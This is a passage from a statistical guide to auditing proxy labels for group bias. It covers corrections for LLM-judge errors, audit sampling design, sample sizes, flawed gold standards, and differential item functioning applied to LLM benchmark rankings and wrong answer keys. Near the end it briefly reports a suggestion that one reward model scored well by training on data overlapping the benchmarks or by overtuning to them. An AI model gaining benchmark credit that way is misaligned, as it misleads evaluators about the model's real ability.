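| Rogan-Gladen | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.7 | 2.4 |
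| PPI++ with the best tuning | 1.6 | 2.3 |

In group B, where the label is weak, Rogan-Gladen gives a worse estimate of the true rate than ignoring the proxy label and counting the true cases in the audit. The method divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is only 0.55 there, so it magnifies every error in its inputs. It also doesn't use the share of true cases in the audit, which is itself an estimate of the true rate when the audit sample is random.

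Chen and colleagues found a larger difference in simulations, where Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals when the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%. They then used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models, to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals. Two language models served as judges, and a random 10% of the human votes served as gold-standard labels. Rogan-Gladen gave 90% confidence intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is almost useless for a win rate that must lie between 0 and 1. The PPI++ intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide.

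Even those may not have been worth the trouble. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 human votes in the audit, but by the usual formula those votes alone would give an interval no wider than about 0.26. In several comparisons the judges were only slightly better than chance, so they could add little. The uncorrected judge scores were misleading, however. In some comparisons, their intervals missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits of the data.

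Choi and colleagues tested when using a judge reduces the number of human labels needed. They had eight language models grade one another's answers to multiple-choice questions and compared a Rogan-Gladen correction with checking random answers by hand. Only 6 of the 56 pairings needed fewer human labels with the judge, and none did on a second test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it graded GPT-5.5, yet the corrected estimate needed about four times as many human labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 answered 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted nearly everything would have looked accurate even if it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. Part of the poor result comes from the choice of correction. PPI++, an alternative, should never need more human labels than direct checking if there is enough data to tune it.

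Rogan-Gladen is still useful when the error rates come from another study, since it doesn't need a random sample of the cases being measured. Edwards and colleagues give the example of a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and was negative for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected rate was 2.4%, but its standard error was 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance came from estimating the specificity on only 32 people. When a condition is rare, a small error in the specificity changes the corrected rate far more than the same error in the sensitivity.

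Error rates estimated on one set of data also have to hold for the data they are used to correct. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar, then corrected the results with one sensitivity and one specificity. The validation data included no pairs in which both reviewers were human, and the paper calls the transfer to those pairs "plausible but untested". If the model missed similarity more often in those pairs, the correction would create a false difference between human and AI reviewers.

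Sometimes the correction gives impossible results. If the label rate is below the assumed false positive rate, the corrected rate is negative, so the error rates can't all be right for that population. This happened in a Danish study of breast cancer, *17β-Hydroxysteroid dehydrogenases 1 and 2*, where the validation sample for one tumour marker was too sparse. The researchers added 100 patients, spread across the categories they wanted to compare. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic judge flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Rogan-Gladen can't recover a rate from a label that is never positive. Prediction-powered inference would use the rate among the human-checked cases, provided the reviewers had chosen them at random.

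### Choosing which cases to check

The simplest sound design draws a random sample of fixed size from each group. Sampling from the whole population can leave a small group with too few cases. If group B makes up 10% of the population, a random sample of 400 will include only about 40 of its members.

Auditors often check only the records that the label has flagged, because people are already looking at those. In the running example, every true case in such an audit has a positive label, so sensitivity appears to be 100% in both groups, which hides the difference the audit was meant to detect. Specificity would appear to be zero, because every non-case in the audit is a false positive. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a related fault, in which positive and negative results get different reference tests. The same fault would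 arise if experts checked one group's labels and less careful reviewers checked the other's.

Adding a few unflagged cases helps only if the auditor weights them. Suppose the audit covers every flagged case and a random 10% of the rest. Per 1,000 people, it finds 180 caught cases and 2 missed cases in group A, and 120 caught and 8 missed in group B. Without weights, these counts give sensitivities of 99% and 94%. Each unflagged case in the audit represents ten in the population, so the weighted counts of missed cases are 20 and 80. The correct sensitivities are therefore 180 out of 200, or 90%, for group A and 120 out of 200, or 60%, for group B.

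The general rule is to weight each audited case by the inverse of its selection probability. According to *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026), the researcher has to control that probability, know it for every case and keep it above zero. It may depend on the group, the proxy label or anything else on record, but given those, it can't also depend on the true answer. An audit of whatever complaints came in doesn't meet these conditions, because nobody knows how likely a given mistake was to produce a complaint.

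Weighting can't make up for having too few missed cases in the subsample. The estimate for group A in the example depends on only 2 missed cases. If the random draw had turned up 4, the estimated sensitivity would have been 82%, and if it had turned up none, the estimate would have been 100%. A simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, warns about this situation.

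Sending human checkers the answers a model is least sure of creates a similar problem. Choi and colleagues point out that such an audit underrepresents the mistakes the model makes with confidence. They propose sorting answers into bands by the model's stated confidence, drawing a random sample from each band and weighting the bands by size. This works even if the stated confidence is inaccurate. In a simulated audit of GPT-5.5 with 200 human labels, the typical error was 2.5 points when each band's share of the labels matched its share of the answers, and 4.6 points when every band got the same number of labels. Nearly all the answers were in a few bands, so splitting the labels equally put too many in the sparse ones.

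Auditors can also collect more gold-standard labels for the group where the proxy label is worse. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) builds on Jerzy Neyman's 1934 rule for dividing a sample between groups. When labels cost the same and the groups matter equally, each group's share should be proportional to the standard deviation of the error that remains after correction. In the running example, 400 labels would be split into about 166 for group A and 234 for group B. Compared with 200 each, this reduces the variance of the estimated gap by only about 3%. Ye and colleagues saved up to 22.7% of the labels in simulated data, where the tasks varied more, but at most 4.5% in a real survey. An equal split is a reasonable default unless one group's labels are known to be much worse.

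A random sample can stop being random when people decline to take part. In the HIV survey, 19 of 244 pregnant participants refused the rapid test, and they were younger and better educated on average than those who agreed. Edwards and colleagues reweighted the results to account for four such characteristics, which moved the estimate only from 2.4% to 2.5%. The adjustment could be much larger in a home-testing scheme where most people never return the kit, and it would not account for unrecorded reasons for refusing.

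### How many gold-standard labels an audit needs

Only true cases carry information about sensitivity, so the calculation starts with them. The standard formula for comparing two proportions, which *Sensitivity, Specificity, Predictive Values, and Accuracy of Three Diagnostic Tests* applies to tests for failed dental anaesthesia, gives the number needed in each group:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{P}(1-\bar{P})} + 0.84\sqrt{P_1(1-P_1) + P_2(1-P_2)}\right)^2}{(P_1 - P_2)^2}.$$

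Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two sensitivities and $\bar{P}$ is their average. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Distinguishing a sensitivity of 90% from one of 60% takes about 32 true cases per group, and distinguishing 90% from 80% takes about 199. Because auditors don't know in advance who the true cases are, they divide the number of true cases needed in each group by that group's true rate to find how many people to check.

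| Sensitivities to tell apart | True cases per group | Labels per group at a 20% true rate | Labels per group at a 5% true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 32 | 160 | 640 |
| 90% and 80% | 199 | 995 | 3,980 |

These are averages, so a random sample of 160 people will often contain fewer than 32 true cases. An auditor who wants to be about 90% sure of finding at least 32 needs roughly 195 labels per group.

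The number of labels needed also depends on what the audit measures. To have the same 80% chance of detecting the 6-point difference in signed error in the running example, an audit needs about 390 labels per group, more than twice as many as for the difference in sensitivity. The signed error averages over everyone, so false positives among the 800 non-cases add noise even though their rate is the same in both groups. Estimating a single sensitivity precisely also takes many labels. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* gives 692 as the number of patients needed to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points when the true rate is 20%.

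Labels for rare conditions are the hardest to check because a random sample contains few true cases. At a true rate of 2%, a sample of 500 people contains about 10. If the label catches 9 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 60% to 99.5%. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, which gives this example, suggests checking extra flagged cases. That will find more true cases, but not the missed ones, which are all unflagged and matter most for estimating sensitivity. In group A of the running example, splitting 500 gold-standard labels evenly between flagged and unflagged people gives a standard error of 3.5 points for the weighted sensitivity, compared with 3.0 for a simple random sample. It would be more useful to oversample unflagged people who are likely cases based on other evidence, such as patients with low medical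 bills but several abnormal blood tests.

### Why buying more proxy labels can make matters worse

An organisation could often buy many thousands of proxy labels for the price of a few hundred gold-standard labels. In the running example, where the true gap is zero, 1,000 proxy labels per group give an estimated gap of 6 points with a standard error of about 1.7 points. With 100,000 per group, the standard error falls below 0.2 points but the estimate is still 6 points, so the extra labels only make people more confident in the wrong answer.

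The harm is greater when the biased labels also decide which cases to label next. Li and colleagues, whose experiments with census records and tweets showed that the apparent direction of unfairness can reverse, compared five ways of choosing new training examples:

- Random sampling picks any unlabeled example.
- Uncertainty sampling picks the example that the current model is least sure about.
- Adaptive sampling favours the group for which the model currently performs worse.
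- A variant of adaptive sampling picks the most uncertain example from that group.
- Fair active learning weighs uncertainty against the expected improvement in a fairness measure.

Adaptive sampling and its variant identify the disadvantaged group by checking the model against the proxy labels. On the census data, where the model looked more accurate for women, a method that relies on this comparison will use its sampling budget on men. Fair active learning makes the same mistake less visibly, because it tries to close a gap that the proxy labels show in the wrong direction.

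The income experiment also shows how proxy labels could mislead a developer about when to stop labeling. After about 80 new labels, fair active learning had closed the gap between men's and women's true positive rates as measured against recorded incomes, but against the simulated construct, women had started out behind and the gap had been growing all along. Proxy labels could also mislead a developer about which method to choose. On both data sets, uncertainty sampling looked like the fairest of the five methods when judged by the proxy labels, but possibly the least fair when judged by the gold standard.

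Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest setting aside part of the labeling budget for a gold-standard sample before buying more of the same labels. Even a small sample might have shown which group the model performed poorly on.

### When the gold standard is wrong

The gold standard in the tweet experiment was a majority vote of three or more crowd workers, who were instructed to consider a tweet's context and not just whether it contained particular words. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may still be biased against African American English, in which case their results understate the problem. Doubts about reference labels are common. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, cites expert disagreement of up to 25% in medical research and about 30% in interpreting satellite images, and warns that even small errors in the reference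 labels can badly distort estimates of sensitivity and of the true rate.

Errors in the gold standard bias a group comparison if they differ between groups. An audit that corrects each group separately replaces the proxy label's rate with the gold standard's rate, so the signed-error identity then applies to the gold standard. Suppose the true rate is 20% in both groups, and the experts miss 10% of true cases in group B and none in group A. The corrected rates are then 20% for group A and 18% for group B, a false gap of 2 points.

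The worst errors are the ones that the gold standard shares with the proxy label. Suppose the experts in the running example find every true case in group A. In group B, they find the 120 cases that the proxy label caught but only 20 of the 80 it missed, perhaps because they rely on the same incomplete medical records. The proxy label then appears to have a sensitivity of 86% in group B (120 of 140 cases), close to the 90% in group A. The corrected rates are 20% in group A and 14% in group B, so the audit reproduces the original 6-point gap and makes it look as though experts have confirmed it.

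If the experts had missed as many cases in group B, but independently of the proxy label, the label's sensitivity would still have appeared to be 60%. A constructed example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* shows the same contrast. The reference test detects only half of all infections, and the new test has a true sensitivity of 80%. The new test's apparent sensitivity stays at 80% if the two tests' errors are unrelated, although its specificity looks worse than it is. If the tests tend to miss the same patients, the apparent sensitivity rises to 96%.

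An auditor who knows the experts' error rates can correct for them. Choi and colleagues do this by applying the Rogan-Gladen formula a second time, with the experts in place of the proxy label. Its inputs would again have to be specific to each group. The correction recovers the true rate even when the experts and the proxy label share mistakes, because it uses only the experts' labels. Recovering the proxy label's sensitivity is harder. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* lists three formulas, but all of them assume that the reference's mistakes are unrelated to the test's among people with the same true status. That assumption fails when the experts and the proxy label share a bias.

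The experts' error rates must also be estimated. One option is to send a random sample of each group's audited cases to a panel that has better evidence and doesn't see the proxy label or the first expert's answer. The size of this second sample then limits the precision of the whole audit, and labels from more first-round experts won't remove that uncertainty. Choi and colleagues conclude that, without such a panel or repeated judgements of the same cases, one fallible human label per case generally can't determine the true rate unless the auditor makes further assumptions.

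## Testing single items for group differences

An auditor who can't get a gold standard may still have many imperfect measures of the same construct. Exam designers are always in this position, because they have no gold standard for mathematical ability, only people's answers to many questions. So they use the whole test to check each question. They match people from different groups on total score and compare how often the matched people get one question right. If the groups' rates still differ, the question shows differential item functioning (DIF).

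The hospital study did something similar when it compared spending among patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The count of conditions served as the total score, and spending was the item under test. An auditor can test other proxy labels this way if there are enough other indicators of the construct to match on.

### Two items, with and without DIF

Testers call the group they are worried about the focal group and the group they compare it with the reference group. At ETS, the American organisation that runs the GRE, the focal group is usually women or an ethnic minority, and the reference group is men or white test-takers.

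Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published the standard method in 1959 for studies of disease. Holland and Thayer (1986) applied it to test questions in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*. The analyst sorts people into strata by total score, counts each group's right and wrong answers within each stratum, and combines the results across strata. Analyses of real tests often use a stratum for every possible score, but two are enough to show how the method works.

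| Item 1: correct answers | Low scorers | High scorers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 10 of 25 (40%) | 60 of 75 (80%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Focal group | 30 of 75 (40%) | 20 of 25 (80%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

Item 1 has a 20-point gap overall but no DIF. Low scorers do equally well in both groups, and so do high scorers. The gap arises only because the reference group has more high scorers, so it is impact.

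| Item 2: correct answers | Low scorers | High scorers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 40 of 100 (40%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Focal group | 30 of 100 (30%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

Item 2 has an overall gap of only 10 points, but the gap remains after matching, so anyone who ranked the two items by overall gap would investigate the wrong one.

To measure the size of the DIF, the Mantel-Haenszel method estimates a common odds ratio. In stratum $k$, let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the numbers of right and wrong answers in the reference group, $C_k$ and $D_k$ the same numbers in the focal group, and $N_k$ the total. Then

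$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k}.$$

A value of 1 means that matched people have the same odds of success in both groups. Item 1 gives exactly 1. For item 2,

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{40 \times 70/200 + 80 \times 30/200}{60 \times 30/200 + 20 \times 70/200} = \frac{14 + 12}{9 + 7} = 1.625.$$

The odds of a right answer are therefore about 1.6 times as high in the reference group as among matched people in the focal group.

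A chi-square test shows whether chance could explain the difference:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{\left(\left|\sum_k A_k - \sum_k E(A_k)\right| - 0.5\right)^2}{\sum_k \mathrm{Var}(A_k)}.$$

Here $E(A_k)$ is the number of right answers we would expect from the reference group if group made no difference. On item 2 that is 35 among the low scorers and 75 among the high scorers. The reference group has 10 more right answers than expected in total, and the variances add up to 20.9. The statistic is 4.3, which is above the 5% threshold of 3.84, so the difference is statistically significant.

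### The ETS classes

ETS converts the odds ratio to its delta scale, on which it also expresses how hard questions are:

$$\text{MH D-DIF} = -2.35 \ln \hat\alpha.$$

Item 2 scores about −1.14, and the minus sign means that the question is harder for the focal group. Zieky gives the rules that ETS uses to sort questions into three classes:

- Class A: the value is below 1.0 in size, or not significantly different from zero.
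- Class B: everything that falls in neither of the other classes.
- Class C: the value is at least 1.5 in size and also significantly greater than 1.0.

Item 2 is in class B. If half of the reference group answers a question correctly, the limit of 1.0 against the focal group means that about 40% of matched people in the focal group answer correctly, and the limit of 1.5 means about 35%. Statistical software often reports DIF in log-odds instead, and Winsteps' *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics* gives the same limits as 0.43 and 0.64.

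The classes depend on both the size of the difference and the strength of the evidence. With the same percentages but half as many people, item 2 would no longer be significant and would move to class A, so a small audit can produce a reassuring list of class A items just because it included too few people.

Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the rule for class C often has low detection rates even when many people take the test. One reason is that if a question's true value is exactly 1.5, the estimate will land below 1.5 about half the time, however many people answer.

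Test developers at ETS choose class A questions when possible. They may use a class C question only if the test plan requires it, and they must then document the reason, have a second reviewer confirm the need and justify why the question is not unfair. If ETS finds class C questions after people take the test but before it reports scores, reviewers who didn't work on the test decide whether to drop them. A class C rating therefore leads to a review but doesn't by itself rule a question out. For instance, questions about military matters tend to be harder for women than for men with the same score, so ETS keeps them out of tests of general skills, but an American history test still has to cover wars.

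### When the direction of DIF changes with ability

Item 2 puts the focal group at a disadvantage among both low and high scorers, by a similar odds ratio (1.56 and 1.71). Psychologists call this uniform DIF. In non-uniform DIF, the difference depends on ability and can even change direction:

| Item 3: correct answers | Low scorers | High scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
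| Focal group | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

For item 3 the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is exactly 1, because the focal group's advantage among low scorers cancels its disadvantage among high scorers. The method can still detect non-uniform DIF when the differences don't cancel. For example, if the groups did equally well among low scorers and differed only among high scorers, the odds ratio would move away from 1.

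In 1990 Hariharan Swaminathan and Jane Rogers proposed logistic regression as a more general test. Paek (2009), in *Three Statistical Testing Procedures in Logistic Regression*, sets it out as three nested models of the log-odds $\eta$ of a right answer, where $T$ is the total score and $G$ marks the group:

$$
\begin{aligned}
M_0:&\quad \eta = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T \\
M_1:&\quad \eta = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 G \\
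M_2:&\quad \eta = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 TG
\end{aligned}
$$

If $M_1$ fits better than $M_0$, the item has uniform DIF. If $M_2$ fits better than $M_1$, the DIF is non-uniform. Swaminathan and Rogers compared $M_0$ directly with $M_2$, which tests for both kinds at once with two degrees of freedom. Likelihood-ratio versions of the tests give these results for the two items:

| Comparison | Item 2 | Item 3 |
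|---|---|---|
| Uniform DIF ($M_0$ against $M_1$) | 4.84 (p = 0.03) | 0.00 (p = 1.00) |
| Non-uniform DIF ($M_1$ against $M_2$) | 0.05 (p = 0.83) | 4.70 (p = 0.03) |
| Either kind ($M_0$ against $M_2$) | 4.88 (p = 0.09) | 4.70 (p = 0.10) |

The combined test misses both items at the 5% level because it tests two parameters when each item needs only one. Paek found the same tendency in simulations of a 41-question test with 100 to 500 people per group, though the differences were small. The specific tests have this advantage only for people who decide in advance which kind of DIF they are looking for. An auditor who runs both specific tests should use a stricter threshold, such as 2.5% for each, and neither item would quite reach significance at that level.

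An auditor loses little by using logistic regression instead of Mantel-Haenszel. *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (Rogers and Swaminathan, 1993) found in simulations that logistic regression detected uniform DIF as well as Mantel-Haenszel did, and non-uniform DIF better. The exception was very hard questions that sharply separate strong from weak test-takers, for which the statistic did not follow its expected distribution. Mantel-Haenszel is still attractive when an auditor mainly expects uniform DIF and doesn't want to assume that the log-odds of success rise linearly with the score.

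### Item response theory

Both methods treat the total score as if it were ability. Item response theory (IRT) instead treats ability as unobserved and models how the chance of a right answer rises with it. In the two-parameter model,

$$P(Y_i = 1 \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta - b_i)}},$$

where $\theta$ is a person's ability. The difficulty $b_i$ is the ability at which someone has an even chance of answering item $i$ correctly, and the discrimination $a_i$ determines how steeply the chance rises. Uniform DIF means that $b_i$ differs between groups. If $a_i$ differs, the two groups' curves cross and the DIF is non-uniform.

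To test an item, the analyst fits the model twice. The compact model gives every item the same parameters in both groups, and the augmented model lets the parameters of the item under test differ. The other items, which keep the same parameters in both groups, are the anchor items that put the groups on one scale. The test statistic is

$$G^2 = 2\left(\ln L_{\text{augmented}} - \ln L_{\text{compact}}\right),$$

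which has two degrees of freedom here. A 50-question test requires 51 fits, one for the compact model and one for each question.

Cohen, Kim and Wollack (1996), in *An Investigation of the Likelihood Ratio Test*, measured how often this test raises false alarms by simulating 50-question exams with no DIF. With the two-parameter model and a 5% threshold, it flagged 5.2% of items with 250 people per group and 5.6% with 1,000, close to the intended rate. With models that add a third parameter for guessing, it flagged too many items, especially at strict thresholds. With one of these models and 1,000 people per group, it flagged 2.2% of items at a threshold of 0.05%. At that rate, an auditor testing a benchmark of 14,000 questions would get about 300 false alarms instead of the expected 7.

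Measurement error in the total score is the main reason to accept the extra complexity. By Kelley's formula, among people with the same total score, those from the group with the higher average tend to be slightly more able, so they will do slightly better even on a fair question. This difference rarely matters with a long, reliable exam, but it could matter a lot with five or ten noisy indicators.

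Matching on the total score works perfectly in one case, the Rasch model, in which all items have the same discrimination. *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning* (Zwick, 1989) cites Holland and Thayer's proof of this. People with equal total scores have the same chance of getting a fair item right, whatever their ability, as long as the total includes that item. This is why testers usually leave the item under test in the matching score, even though this looks circular. The result does not hold in general when discriminations differ.

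IRT also helps when people have answered different sets of questions, because the model can place them on one scale even though their totals are not comparable. But the auditor has to assume that the model is right and usually needs more data. Kondratek and Grudniewska (2014), in *Comparison of Mantel–Haenszel with IRT procedures for DIF detection*, simulated both methods and found that Mantel-Haenszel had more power to detect uniform DIF.

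### Biased items in the matching score

A more serious problem with the total score is that it includes the biased items. Suppose 5 of a test's 20 questions are unfair to the focal group, whose members answer each of them correctly 20 percentage points less often than equally able people in the reference group. Focal-group members then lose one point on average (5 × 0.2), so an analyst who matches on the total compares them with reference-group members who are less able by the equivalent of one point. If that difference in ability is spread evenly over the 20 questions, it amounts to 5 percentage points on each. The fair questions will appear to favour the focal group by 5 percentage points, and the unfair ones will appear to disadvantage it by only 15.

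| Unfair questions out of 20 | Apparent gap on fair questions | Apparent gap on unfair questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +5 points | −15 points |
| 10 | +10 points | −10 points |
| 15 | +15 points | −5 points |

In every row the true gaps are 0 and −20. The apparent gaps always add up to zero over the whole test, because people with equal totals have, by definition, the same number of right answers. DIF statistics based on the total can therefore show only that some questions are more biased than others, and cannot detect a bias shared by all of them.

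The usual remedy is purification. At ETS, analysts run a preliminary analysis, remove the questions with high DIF values from the matching score and run the analysis again. In the version of the IRT test that Cohen and colleagues describe, the analyst removes the item with the largest significant DIF, refits and repeats until no remaining item has significant DIF. In the example with 5 unfair questions, either procedure would ideally remove those 5 and match people on the other 15, so the gaps would appear at their true sizes.

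When 15 questions are unfair, the fair ones look like the outliers, so purification would begin by removing them. With 10 fair and 10 unfair, two explanations fit the data equally well: either half of the questions are unfair to the focal group, or the other half are unfair to the reference group. No statistic based on these answers can decide between the two, so anyone who uses anchor items has to argue from outside knowledge that those items are fair.

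Purification can also do harm when most questions are fair. If some questions favour one group and others favour the other group equally, their effects cancel and the total is already a good matching score. Removing those questions only makes the score noisier, because it is based on fewer questions. Zwick's 2012 review found that purification improves detection when most DIF runs in one direction but can reduce it when DIF is balanced. Zwick recommends purification when nobody knows which pattern to expect.

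A fair question can also show DIF. Zieky describes a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few geometry questions. People with the same total score will be alike in algebra but may differ in geometry, so if one group knows more geometry, the geometry questions will show DIF. Purification would remove them, leaving a test of algebra alone. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the test is supposed to measure.

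### Families of language models as groups

Benchmarks for language models are structured like exams. The models are the test-takers, each question is an item, and a right answer is a proxy label for some broader ability. Leaderboards often rank models that differ by less than one percentage point, so questions that happen to suit one developer's models could change the order.

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) tested this with the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral (including Mixtral) and Phi families of open models. They used published records of which questions each model answered correctly on five benchmarks. MMLU covers school and professional subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of it. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) collects difficult reasoning tasks. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation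 of a passage, and WinoGrande tests whether it can tell what a pronoun refers to.

Matching on the total score would run straight into the geometry problem, since one family might be better at law and another at mathematics. Zheng and Yang instead modelled the log-odds that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly as

$$\xi_{im} = \eta_{im} + b_i + \delta_{i,f(m)}.$$

This resembles the logistic regression test for uniform DIF. The term $\eta_{im}$ replaces the total score with a profile of several abilities, $b_i$ is the easiness of the question, and $\delta_{i,f(m)}$ is the remaining advantage or disadvantage of the model's family. Zheng and Yang learned the profiles without using family names and chose the number of dimensions by how well the profiles predicted answers held back from the fit. They chose 8 dimensions for WinoGrande and 128 for BBH and MMLU. A question's DIF is the difference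 between its largest and smallest family effects.

The rest of the procedure was as follows:

1. Divide the models into two halves so that nobody who uploaded a model has models in both.
2. Estimate DIF in one half of the models, with three rounds of purification.
3. Within each subject and band of difficulty, keep the half of the questions with the least DIF, and weight them so that the mix of subjects and difficulty stays the same.
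4. Score the other half of the models on those questions, then swap the two halves and repeat.

Any shorter test will reorder some models by chance. To measure this effect, Zheng and Yang also drew 1,000 random subsets of the same length, with the same mix of subjects and difficulty, and counted how often these subsets reversed the order of two models. They focused on near-tied pairs, meaning models from different families and uploaders whose scores on the full benchmark were within one percentage point of each other.

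| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed by low-DIF questions | Reversed by random questions (median) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 |
| BBH | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

If the order on the full benchmark were unrelated to the order on the low-DIF questions, half of the pairs would reverse. On MMLU-Pro, close to half did. In the first four benchmarks, none of the 1,000 random subsets reversed as many pairs as the low-DIF questions did. But the overall rankings barely changed. Among all pairs of models from different families, near-tied or not, only 2.5% to 4.2% reversed.

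WinoGrande has only 1,267 questions, so scoring models on a random half of them reorders many close pairs. It also shows that DIF need not affect a ranking. Its questions favoured largely the same model families in both halves of the models, with a typical correlation of 0.47, yet dropping the questions with the most DIF reversed no more pairs than dropping questions at random.

### What the reversals don't show

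The results are not evidence that benchmarks favour certain families or that the low-DIF questions give the true ranking.

Some of the effect is unrelated to differences between families. Zheng and Yang found that, among near-tied pairs from the same family, low-DIF questions still reversed about 10 percentage points more pairs than random questions did, on every benchmark except WinoGrande. The additional effect for pairs from different families was 6.7 to 18.0 points. It was smallest on BBH, where most of the excess in the table would have occurred without any difference between families.

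The size of the effect also depends on how the analyst adjusts for ability. The main analysis used a fast approximation to a multidimensional IRT model. When Zheng and Yang fitted such a model directly, the excess fell from 24.4 to 9.2 points on MMLU and from 16.9 to 7.5 on BBH. It remained statistically significant on all four benchmarks. They did not repeat the same-family comparison with this model, so it is unclear how much of the smaller excess on BBH, if any, comes from families.

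No model family scored consistently higher on the low-DIF questions than on the full benchmarks. Gemma models gained 2.0 points on MMLU but lost 0.5 on HellaSwag, while Llama models lost 1.5 points on HellaSwag and gained 0.1 on WinoGrande. If one developer's models had a general advantage in answering multiple-choice questions, their scores should have shifted in the same direction more often.

The remaining DIF may be real ability, which is the hardest objection to answer. A family that is unusually good at organic chemistry will show DIF on those questions unless the ability profiles capture that strength, and removing the questions would then hide it. Some results suggest that the profiles missed something. In five of the ten fits, predictions were best with the largest number of dimensions tried, though Zheng and Yang chose fewer because the improvement was within the margin of error.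 They also tried to pair each low-DIF question with a discarded one that drew on nearly the same abilities. With a strict limit on how different the two could be, they found only one such pair in all of MMLU, so the low-DIF questions and the rest may measure different things.

The discarded questions are not obviously the faulty ones either. When Zheng and Yang swapped each low-DIF question on MMLU for the most similar discarded question, without the strict limit, the new set reversed 43.0% of near-tied pairs, slightly more than the 40.7% for the low-DIF set. This is not very surprising, because the full score is roughly the average of the scores on the two halves, so a model that scores above its full score on one half must score below it on the other.

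Two language models also labelled 250 high-DIF questions and 250 matched controls for features such as wordplay, negation and quantitative reasoning, without knowing which were which. No feature was reliably more common in the high-DIF questions. A human reviewer at ETS can often guess why a question about football is harder for women, but nobody has a comparable explanation for these high-DIF questions, so there is no basis for calling them unfair. The study does show that a lead of less than one point between models from different families is weak evidence that one is better, because a different but equally reasonable choice of questions could easily reverse the lead.

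### Finding wrong answer keys with item response theory

Sometimes a benchmark question gives misleading results because its official answer is wrong. In one preference benchmark, the answer marked as better advises business travellers that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in meetings. A model that knows more about Japan is less likely to choose this answer, and so more likely to be marked wrong.

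Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this reversal to look for errors in seven benchmarks. Their model adds two parameters to the usual curve:

$$P(Y_{im} = 1) = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_m - b_i)}}.$$

The floor $c_i$ allows for guessing, and the ceiling $d_i$ is the chance that an extremely able model agrees with the official answer. For a sound question, the ceiling should be near 1, even if the question is very hard. If the official answer is wrong, the ceiling may be near 0. Land and Bikel first estimated the abilities of 114 models from questions on which stronger models did better. They then fitted each question twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flagged the questions where 0 fitted better.

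They flagged 874 of about 19,000 questions. Of these, 81% had a wrong official answer or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, excluding matters of opinion, 95% had a wrong answer. Some errors came from older data sets that the benchmark's makers had copied without checking, and others from mechanical rules for building questions. For instance, one benchmark paired a deliberately brief answer with a detailed answer containing a planted flaw. It marked the brief answer as better, but the brevity could do more harm than the flaw.

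Those percentages need some caution because the verdicts came from GPT-5.4, which weighed the judgements of several strong language models. The method flags questions on which strong models disagree with the official answer, so if those models make the same error, both the method and the check will repeat it, as happens when a gold standard shares its errors with the proxy label. Ranking questions by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the official answer is much simpler and did almost as well, with 91.5% precision in the top 200.

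Wrong answers in a benchmark also affect models differently. Most reward models agreed with the official answer on 38% of the flagged errors in the preference benchmarks, but one, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed on 78%. Land and Bikel suggest that its 40 million training examples, drawn from public preference data, may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. The response records aren't enough to determine which happened. Either way, the model gets credit for repeating errors that its competitors avoid, so its overall score overstates how well it judges answers.

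## Testing whether a set of indicators means the same in every group

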